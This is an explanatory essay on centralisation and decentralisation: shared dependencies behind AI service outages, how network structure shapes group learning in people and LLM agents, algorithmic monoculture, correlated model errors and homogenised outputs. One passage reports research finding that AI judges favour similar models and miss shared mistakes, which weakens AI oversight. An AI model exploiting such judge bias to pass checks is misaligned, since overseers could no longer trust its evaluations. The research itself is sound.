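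A month later, a fault at Cloudflare affected two competing chatbots at once. Cloudflare's content delivery network serves about 20% of all websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). On 18 November 2025, a file its software used doubled in size. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a size limit and made the software fail, according to the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025). The disruption lasted about five and a half hours. Cloudflare's architecture was about as decentralised as a company can make it, but every machine received the same file from the same source.

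### What a backup is worth

Suppose a business can use any of three AI providers, and each is down 1% of the time because of its own faults. If the failures are independent, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01³), or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose all three also depend on one delivery network, which is down 0.5% of the time.

| Providers available | All down, no shared dependency | All down, with the shared dependency |
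|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours a year | 131 hours a year |
| 2 | 53 minutes a year | 45 hours a year |
| 3 | 32 seconds a year | 44 hours a year |

With the shared dependency, the business loses all three providers about 5,000 times as often as it would if they failed independently. A second provider is still well worth having, but a third saves less than an hour of downtime a year, and a fourth would save almost nothing. A second delivery network could remove most of the remaining 44 hours. This calculation covers only whether providers respond, and providers that are all working may still make the same mistakes.

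Several models from one company are poor backups for each other because they can fail at the same time. On 23 November 2026, errors rose on five named Claude models and others at once, and the problem lasted 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

Separate AI companies may rely on the same infrastructure without their customers knowing. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had outages within a few hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". ITPro reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which is in Memphis. Claude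 and Grok may therefore have failed for the same reason, though neither company has confirmed it.

OpenAI blamed its outage on its own routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared failure at a cloud company or network, but noted that a hidden dependency was still possible.

The overlap was unusual, but a single overlap can't settle whether the companies share a weak point. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime figures for the previous 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about 2.8 minutes in 90 days. OpenAI's routing error alone lasted 34 minutes, and Claude's errors did not fully end until about an hour after that. By a rough calculation, chance would produce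 a 34-minute overlap about once in three years at those rates, so a coincidence is unlikely on any given day but quite possible over several years.

ITPro also reports speculation that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI didn't mention this in its explanation, but such an overload could happen even if the companies shared no suppliers. A backup service that can handle its own customers may fail when other services' customers switch to it, so providers need spare capacity as well as independence.

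## How communication links affect what a group learns

Baran wanted every surviving station to be able to reach every other, and extra links can only help with that. But they can do harm when the people on a network are trying to find something out. If everyone hears of an early success or failure at once, they may all act on it and stop looking for something better. Centralisation and decentralisation here describe how information flows within a group, regardless of who owns the equipment that carries it.

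### Wheels and circles

The first well-known experiments on this took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Alex Bavelas had worked out ways to describe a group's structure mathematically. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, his student Leavitt (1949) seated five students at a round table with partitions between them. Each had a card showing five symbols from a set of six, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The students had to find it by passing written notes through slots, and each problem ended only when all five knew the answer.

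Leavitt could block slots so that the links within a group formed a circle, a chain, a Y or a wheel. In the wheel, which is Baran's star, four people could write only to a fifth in the middle. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

Every pattern needs at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. But the pattern with the fewest messages isn't necessarily the quickest. Suppose each person writes one message at a time and each message takes one step. The wheel then needs five steps, because the person in the middle has to write four replies in turn. A perfectly coordinated circle can finish in three steps by sending 14 messages.

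Leavitt found that real circles were disorganised, erratic and leaderless, and sent a lot of messages. The wheels soon organised themselves around the person in the middle and needed few messages, but most of their members enjoyed the work less than people in the circles did.

Leavitt's problem required no judgement, since anyone who knew all five cards could see the answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Marvin Shaw gave similar groups harder problems, such as arithmetic with several steps, and the circle tended to solve them faster than the wheel. Shaw attributed this to the person in the middle becoming overloaded, and Harari explains the failures of Soviet planning the same way.

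### How shared evidence can mislead everyone

Leavitt gave his participants the facts on cards, but scientists have to decide which facts to collect, and their beliefs affect the choice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using what economists call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it.

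In Zollman's example, four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works, but a new one may be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Researchers C and D think the new one is probably better, so they try it, while A and B keep using the old one and learn nothing about the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better but C and D both get disappointing results. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. Her own result lowers the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56. If she also learns of C's result, the odds fall to 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

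| Researcher | Belief at the start | If she sees only her own results | If all four share results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If they share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and nobody tries the new treatment again, even though it is better. The chance of this is 0.4², or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have run another trial, with a 60% chance of an encouraging result. Peer review, one of Harari's self-correcting mechanisms, might not catch the mistake, because each researcher reasoned correctly from the evidence she had.

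Zollman then simulated larger groups arranged as a circle, a wheel or a complete network, in which everyone was linked to everyone else. His version of the wheel kept the links around the rim and added one person linked to everybody. The circle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster.

Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) best predicted success, and sparse networks did better. Having some members with many more links than others made no difference. The wheel's weakness therefore came from how many people saw each result, and equalising links by connecting everyone to everyone else made things worse.

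### When the harm disappears

The two treatments in Zollman's model had almost equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with other values. With ten researchers, each collecting 1,000 results per round, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. Smaller batches of results increased the advantage, because small samples mislead more often.

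The circle's advantage in accuracy was smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the circle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the circle took 1,977. Few research fields would wait almost a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point, especially when choosing the wrong treatment would cause only one extra failure per thousand patients. The circle's advantage could matter more for a rare disease, where even an important difference may be hard to detect in the few cases available.

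Other simulations also suggest that the danger is limited to hard problems. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups settled on a wrong answer only in the complete network, and only in isolated cases on the more difficult problems.

Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to address a shortage of data by withholding data. They prefer to let everyone see all the results while some stubborn researchers keep testing the unpopular option, or to require more evidence before anyone abandons it. A later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this view, since the complete network did better than the circle when researchers often tried the option they thought was worse. Zollman (2025) now concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

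### Simulated searchers and human ones

Most practical problems have more than two possible solutions. Researchers often represent these problems as a landscape, in which each location is a possible solution and its height is the payoff. On a rugged landscape, someone who only walks uphill may get stuck on a small hill and never find the highest one.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such a search in 2007. Each searcher copied a neighbour who was doing better, or tried a small change if no neighbour was. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else did worse in the long run than groups arranged in a lattice, where searchers saw only those nearby.

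One searcher might be at the top of a hill worth 60 points while another is at 50 on the slope of a hill worth 100. If the second sees his score immediately, she copies him and abandons the better hill. If the news takes a few rounds to reach her, she may already have climbed past 60, and he will copy her instead.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite with human participants in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Participants chose points on a hidden landscape over 15 rounds and saw what three neighbours had chosen and earned. The eight networks tested had the same number of links, but the average distance between two people ranged from 2.20 steps in the fastest network to 3.87 in the slowest. Groups in the faster networks earned more, even on a landscape that was supposed to favour slow ones.

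The main explanation is that people copied less than Lazer and Friedman's searchers. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) analysed data from the original experiment and found that only 54% of people's choices after the first round were close to one a neighbour had just made. People's choices stayed varied long enough for the group to benefit from fast communication. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) produced both results in simulations by changing how members learn from one another. Well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, and poorly connected groups did better when members copied the best performer.

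The two studies also compared different networks. The fast network that had done badly in Lazer and Friedman's simulation linked everybody directly. Mason and Watts gave nobody more than three neighbours, so they did not test that arrangement.

The human result is also less certain than one might expect from the number of experiments. In the 232 games that He and colleagues analysed, each extra step of average distance between members lowered a group's score by 4.65 points, a difference of about 8 points between the fastest and slowest networks. But there were only eight networks, and when they compared the networks' average scores, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

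Another human experiment, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, supports Lazer and Friedman. In its data science competitions, slow networks beat fast ones in every trial. It measured the quality of groups' solutions, including the best one they found, whereas Mason and Watts counted participants' earnings from every round. Their measure rewards a group for finding a decent solution early, even if a slower group would eventually find a better one.

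These studies treat a link mainly as a chance to see and copy someone else's solution. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds collaboration, in which people combine different skills to find solutions they could not find alone. In its simulations, groups that only copied often did worse than the same people working separately. When members mostly copied, networks that spread information slowly did best, but when members mostly collaborated, highly connected networks did best.

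### Estimates and the influence of a hub

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola studied a different task, in which people estimate a number. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because the errors partly cancel out. Earlier researchers had worried that discussion would make the average less accurate by making the guesses more alike.

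The experiment, which is also a chapter of Becker (2018), *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, involved 1,360 people in groups of 40. They answered questions such as how many sweets a jar held, and won money for accuracy. Each person guessed alone, then revised the guess twice. In 13 decentralised groups everyone had the same number of links, and in 13 centralised groups one randomly chosen person had far more links than the rest. Before each revision, people in both kinds of group saw the average guess of the people they were linked to. Eight control groups revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

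| Arrangement | Change in error of the group's mean | Change in error of its median |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Not significant | Not significant |
| Equal links | −10% | −12% |
| Hub's first guess pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Hub's first guess pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

In the decentralised groups, the spread of guesses shrank by 43%, yet the groups became more accurate, apparently because people with good first guesses changed them less. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 70 and 50, averaging 70. Each sees the average of the other two guesses. If the first person gives her own guess 80% of the weight and the others give theirs 40%, the new guesses are 84, 70 and 68, and the average rises to 74. If all three had given their own guesses 40%, the average would have stayed at 70.

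In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the hub's first guess, whether that guess was good or bad. Across all the questions, the groups did not reliably improve. An organisation that knows who its best estimator is might do better by putting that person in the middle, but Becker and co-authors chose their hubs at random.

Simulations in the same study suggest that the number of links does not affect such estimates, as long as everyone has equal influence. Zollman found the reverse, that density mattered and inequality did not. People in an estimation task already have some information, and the danger is that one person's guess will outweigh the rest, whereas in a bandit problem the danger is that people will stop collecting information.

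Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. But Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 4,002 people and concluded that a network's structure is not enough to predict whether social influence will help a crowd.

A hub may also be useful for searching if it receives information as well as sending it. According to *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, centralisation has advantages when links run in both directions, but not in the one-way networks common online, where a core broadcasts to everyone else.

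### Groups of AI agents

Developers now often have several AI agents work together on a task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four common arrangements: layers, a central coordinator, direct links without a coordinator, and a shared pool of messages.

He and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the human findings apply to such groups. They put 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on Mason and Watts's eight networks and had them search new landscapes for 15 rounds. Agents chose the exact centre of the map in all but three of their 7,680 first moves. The 16 agents therefore began with almost the same information, and the network's shape had no significant effect on their earnings.

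He and his colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random. Average earnings rose by 9.4 points out of a possible 100. Faster networks now did significantly better, as they had with people, but the difference between the fastest and slowest was only about 2 points. Slow networks had no advantage on the rugged landscapes.

| | People | Agents, usual prompt | Agents, random start |
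|---|---|---|---|
| Choices close to a neighbour's last one | 54% | 77% | 86% |
| Correlation between copying and earnings | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Average distance between members at the end | 10 cells | 2–3 cells | 2–3 cells |

The agents copied more than people did, and their copying depended less on success. Once they had gathered in one place, they could learn little new from their neighbours, and by the last round the network's shape no longer mattered, even after a random start. The human finding therefore applies to agents only partly, and only when something makes them begin differently. Other agents may explore more, since He and colleagues used only one prompt wording and one model, which is well behind the current frontier.

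Reviews of other experiments suggest that agents usually don't need to hear from everyone. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that groups of language models do best with moderately sparse links, because too few links prevent agents from pooling what they know and too many spread every error to the whole group. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which sparse links maintained or improved reasoning with less computing.

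The effect of dense links depends on the task in artificial teams too. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), simulated teams of eight did better with dense links when they had to coordinate their actions. In negotiations, however, dense links could lead them to settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones.

### Which structure suits which task

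| Task | Structure that suits it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting simple facts | A hub | Good for small groups |
| Solving problems that would overload one person | Direct links between members | Good for small groups |
| Estimating a number | Equal influence, with few or many links | A large experiment, though the type of question also matters |
| Choosing between options that people must try | Many links, or few if evidence is scarce and the options are similar | Simulations only |
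| Searching for a new solution | Few links if members copy the best performer, short paths if they keep exploring | Human experiments disagree |
| Combining different skills | Many links | Simulations only |

A group whose work has several stages may need more than one of these structures. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work and those with less were better at innovating, although the effects were modest. Teams that spread coordination among their members did better across the 34 tasks tested.

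A group can change when its members communicate as well as who communicates with whom. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) in which groups that communicated intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact, because the breaks let members explore independently. A team of people or AI agents could do the same by working separately at first and then comparing results, while at least one member keeps testing an option the others have dropped.

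## What happens when many decisions rest on similar models

Nearly all 16 agents in He and colleagues' experiment began at the same point, before seeing any neighbour's choice, because they were copies of one model. Separate organisations can make the same mistakes for the same reason, even if they never communicate. This is the danger of monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can kill every plant in a single-crop field. A monoculture concentrates the source of judgements, even though many different companies may own the models.

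### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

The usual worry about monoculture is that a sudden shock will make everyone fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm in ordinary conditions too. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

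Suppose Ana would be worth $100,000 to either of two firms, Ben $20,000 and Carl nothing. Every ranking puts Carl second, which is too high. A firm's own ranking puts Ana first half the time and Ben first the other half, while the algorithm puts Ana first 80% of the time and Ben first 20%.

If both firms use their own rankings, the one that hires first gains $60,000 on average. Half the time, the other firm has the same favourite and is left with Carl. Otherwise it also gains $60,000 on average, so the firm that hires second gains $30,000 on average. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each expects to gain $45,000. If both use the algorithm, the first to hire gains an average of 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 20,000 = $84,000, but the other always gets Carl, so each firm expects only $42,000.

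| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | $45,000 | $39,000 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,000 | $42,000 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up $3,000 worse off than if neither had. When two firms share a ranking, one gets the top candidate and the other gets the second, whereas separate rankings would give them two opinions about who is best.

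Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however good two firms' own rankings of candidates are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof covers a broad class of rankings that meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

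Sharing a better algorithm can still benefit the firms. In the example, they lose only if the algorithm puts Ana first between 75% and 87.5% of the time. At 90%, each would expect $46,000 and sharing would be an improvement. Later theory also suggests that the loss is often modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms avoid much of the harm by using the shared ranking strategically instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

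### The same person rejected everywhere

Employers can hire good people on average and still treat some applicants badly. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper measures it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were unrelated. If three employers each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are unrelated, all three should reject the same applicant 12.5% (0.5³) of the time. If they use the same ranking, all three reject the same 50% of applicants, and the measure is 50/12.5 = 4.

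Employers' hiring decisions overlapped even before they had algorithms, because managers look for similar things and share some prejudices. But prejudice varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met bias at one firm might be treated fairly at the next. If both firms bought screening software from the same supplier, the applicant could lose that second chance. HireVue, one such supplier, had 700 corporate customers in 2021, including more than 30 of America's 100 largest companies.

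Bommasani and colleagues proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing an underlying model did not always. Systems built on the same model had more mistakes in common when developers left that model unchanged and trained only a thin layer on top than when they retrained the whole model for each task.

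In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated the hiring case with real résumés and 20 language models from five companies. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. If all 20 had used one model, 75% would have got none. With 20 different models, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable, but using different models did not make the firms' decisions independent.

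### Many owners, similar models

To find out how alike models are in general, Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

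The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models.

That objection doesn't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. On Helm, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by only about 2 percentage points, but agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

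Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that more accurate models made more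 similar mistakes.

Nobody has fully explained this, but competing developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Some start from another company's model, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1. Others use distillation, training a model on a different model's answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of heavy distillation in most of the models it tested, though not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao.

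Counting owners therefore says little about diversity, and a single owner can sometimes supply more of it than many owners do.

| | Similar judgements | Varied judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Every employer buys the same ranking | A vendor combines rankings it built independently |
| Many owners | Start-ups adapt the same parent model | Firms use their own data and methods |

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares ways of scoring candidates in simulated hiring markets. Firms did best when they all used the average of many independent estimates of each candidate. They did almost as well when each firm used its own estimate, and worse when they all used one ordinary estimate. The best arrangement was a monoculture in the sense that every firm used the same scores, but each score combined many estimates.

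How similar two models are also depends on the task. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. This is the reverse of the pattern on the leaderboards. But in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, Claude and Gemini were the most alike of all the pairs, at 0.60. A buyer who wants two independent opinions therefore has to measure how similar the models are on the task they will be used for.

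### What ten opinions are worth

Correlation limits what anyone can gain by asking several models and averaging their answers. Suppose each of *n* models makes errors with variance σ² (the average squared size of an error around its mean), and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of σ², one for each model, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives it:

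ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*.

Averaging more models reduces only the part of the error variance that the models don't share. With ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average has 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64% of one model's error variance, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
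| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

As *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out, the formula is the same as the one for the risk of a portfolio of shares. An investor who buys a hundred bank shares is still exposed to a banking crisis. If all the models share a bias, averaging them doesn't reduce it.

Dividing 1 by the share of error variance that remains after averaging gives the number of independent models that would do as well. For ten models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.6, that number is about 1.6. Kohli applied this calculation to nine models from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual abilities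 would have reached 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

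A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges (models with various prompts). Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted it. Using the best model alone requires knowing in advance which one it is.

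Models may be most likely to share errors on new events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared forecasts by four Claude models and two Qwen models. The average correlation of their errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later ones, probably because all six made cautious guesses about later events based on how often such things usually happen. That is sensible for each model alone, but it makes a second model's forecast less informative when users have the least information.

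Correlated errors also make AI less reliable at supervising other AI. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a bigger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher when both answered the questions as multiple choice. Using another company's model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. The models in these two studies are now well behind the frontier, and newer judges may be better at spotting mistakes without necessarily being more independent.

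### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Many requests have no single right answer, and when models respond to these alike, the result is less variety rather than a shared error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

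Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same request resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The comparison of time to a river still appeared in 90% of the original answers they re-examined, but they point out that people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

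*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Of the trees they named, 95% were oaks. When told only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Even the less common answers were alike, with mustard making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is better evidence of convergence than the similarity scores, although agreement on single words may not carry over to longer writing such as stories.

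The convergence seems to begin early in training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used about 1,000 examples to teach a version of Llama that had learned only to continue text to follow instructions. One example compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not use the sandwich, and 48% of its answers used a river. The training examples had to include five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor before the model adopted it, but one copy was enough to reinforce a likely one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to follow instructions reveals and amplifies preferences it already has. If so, two companies that train on similar text may get similar answers even if they write their instruction examples separately.

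Models can also make some aspects of work more alike without affecting others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants appear to have standardised the style of programs entered in data science contests, while the contestants' approaches to the problems stayed diverse.

### What sameness is good for

A shared coding style helps programmers read one another's work. Sharing a model also spreads its cost over many users, who may get a far better model than they could have built alone. In the hiring example, a good enough algorithm made both firms better off even though they then had only one opinion of each applicant between them.

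Applicants can also gain when firms share a model. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 people. When all the firms used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked more, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. This helps people who have little time to apply, but not someone the shared model ranks last.

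A shared model also gives a regulator one place to find and fix a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given model for screening job applicants wrongly rejects people with career gaps. On average, 10% of firms will have this flaw whether they share one model or use 20 independent ones. With one model, there is a 90% chance that no firm has the flaw and a 10% chance that every firm does. With 20, there is an 88% chance that at least one model is flawed, but applicants can almost always find a firm that treats them fairly. Sharing is safer where flaws are found quickly and the owner can be made to fix them, but independent models are safer where a flaw could go unnoticed for years.

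### Which remedies work

Changing how votes are counted has helped little. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate models and estimating each model's typical mistakes. Of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Choosing models that make different mistakes is more promising. If the average correlation among Kohli's nine models fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Family made much less difference in Kohli's panel. To choose models this way, buyers would need to see each model's answer to each question, and Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track such correlations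 routinely.

Users can get some variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the study did not test whether the answers were good.

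Developers could also train models to differ from one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so diversity need not always reduce accuracy. But developers earn more from making a model accurate than from making its errors different from those of other models, and Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that changes late in training may not be enough.

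Rewarding language models for making different choices from one another may not make them do so. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which people varied their choices when that earned them more, while language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own simulated freight market, AI agents acting for shippers at first strongly agreed about which carriers to use. Whether the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. If a popular carrier fills up or raises its prices, even identical agents have a reason to choose another, but a screening model that repeatedly rejects the same applicant gets no such signal.

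## How one model can be trained across many sites

Competing companies often end up with similar models, and few organisations can afford to train a large alternative from scratch. Supporters of decentralised training, such as Long and Brukhman, hope many owners of smaller machines could train one together. Engineers have made this possible for medium-sized models by reducing how much data the machines must send one another. Control hasn't always been spread as widely as the machines, because somebody still decides who may join and which contributions count.

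### Why training normally happens in one place

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which has one number for each weight, showing how changing that weight would affect the error. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly. To speed this up, developers give each of many machines a copy of the model and a share of each batch. The machines average their gradients after every batch so that their copies stay identical.

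Inside a data centre this takes a fraction of a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million:

- Training needs 14.8 trillion / 63 million, or about 235,000 updates.
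- For each update, a machine sends and receives 671 billion numbers of 32 bits. That takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million seconds, or about 8.3 days.
- All the updates together take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

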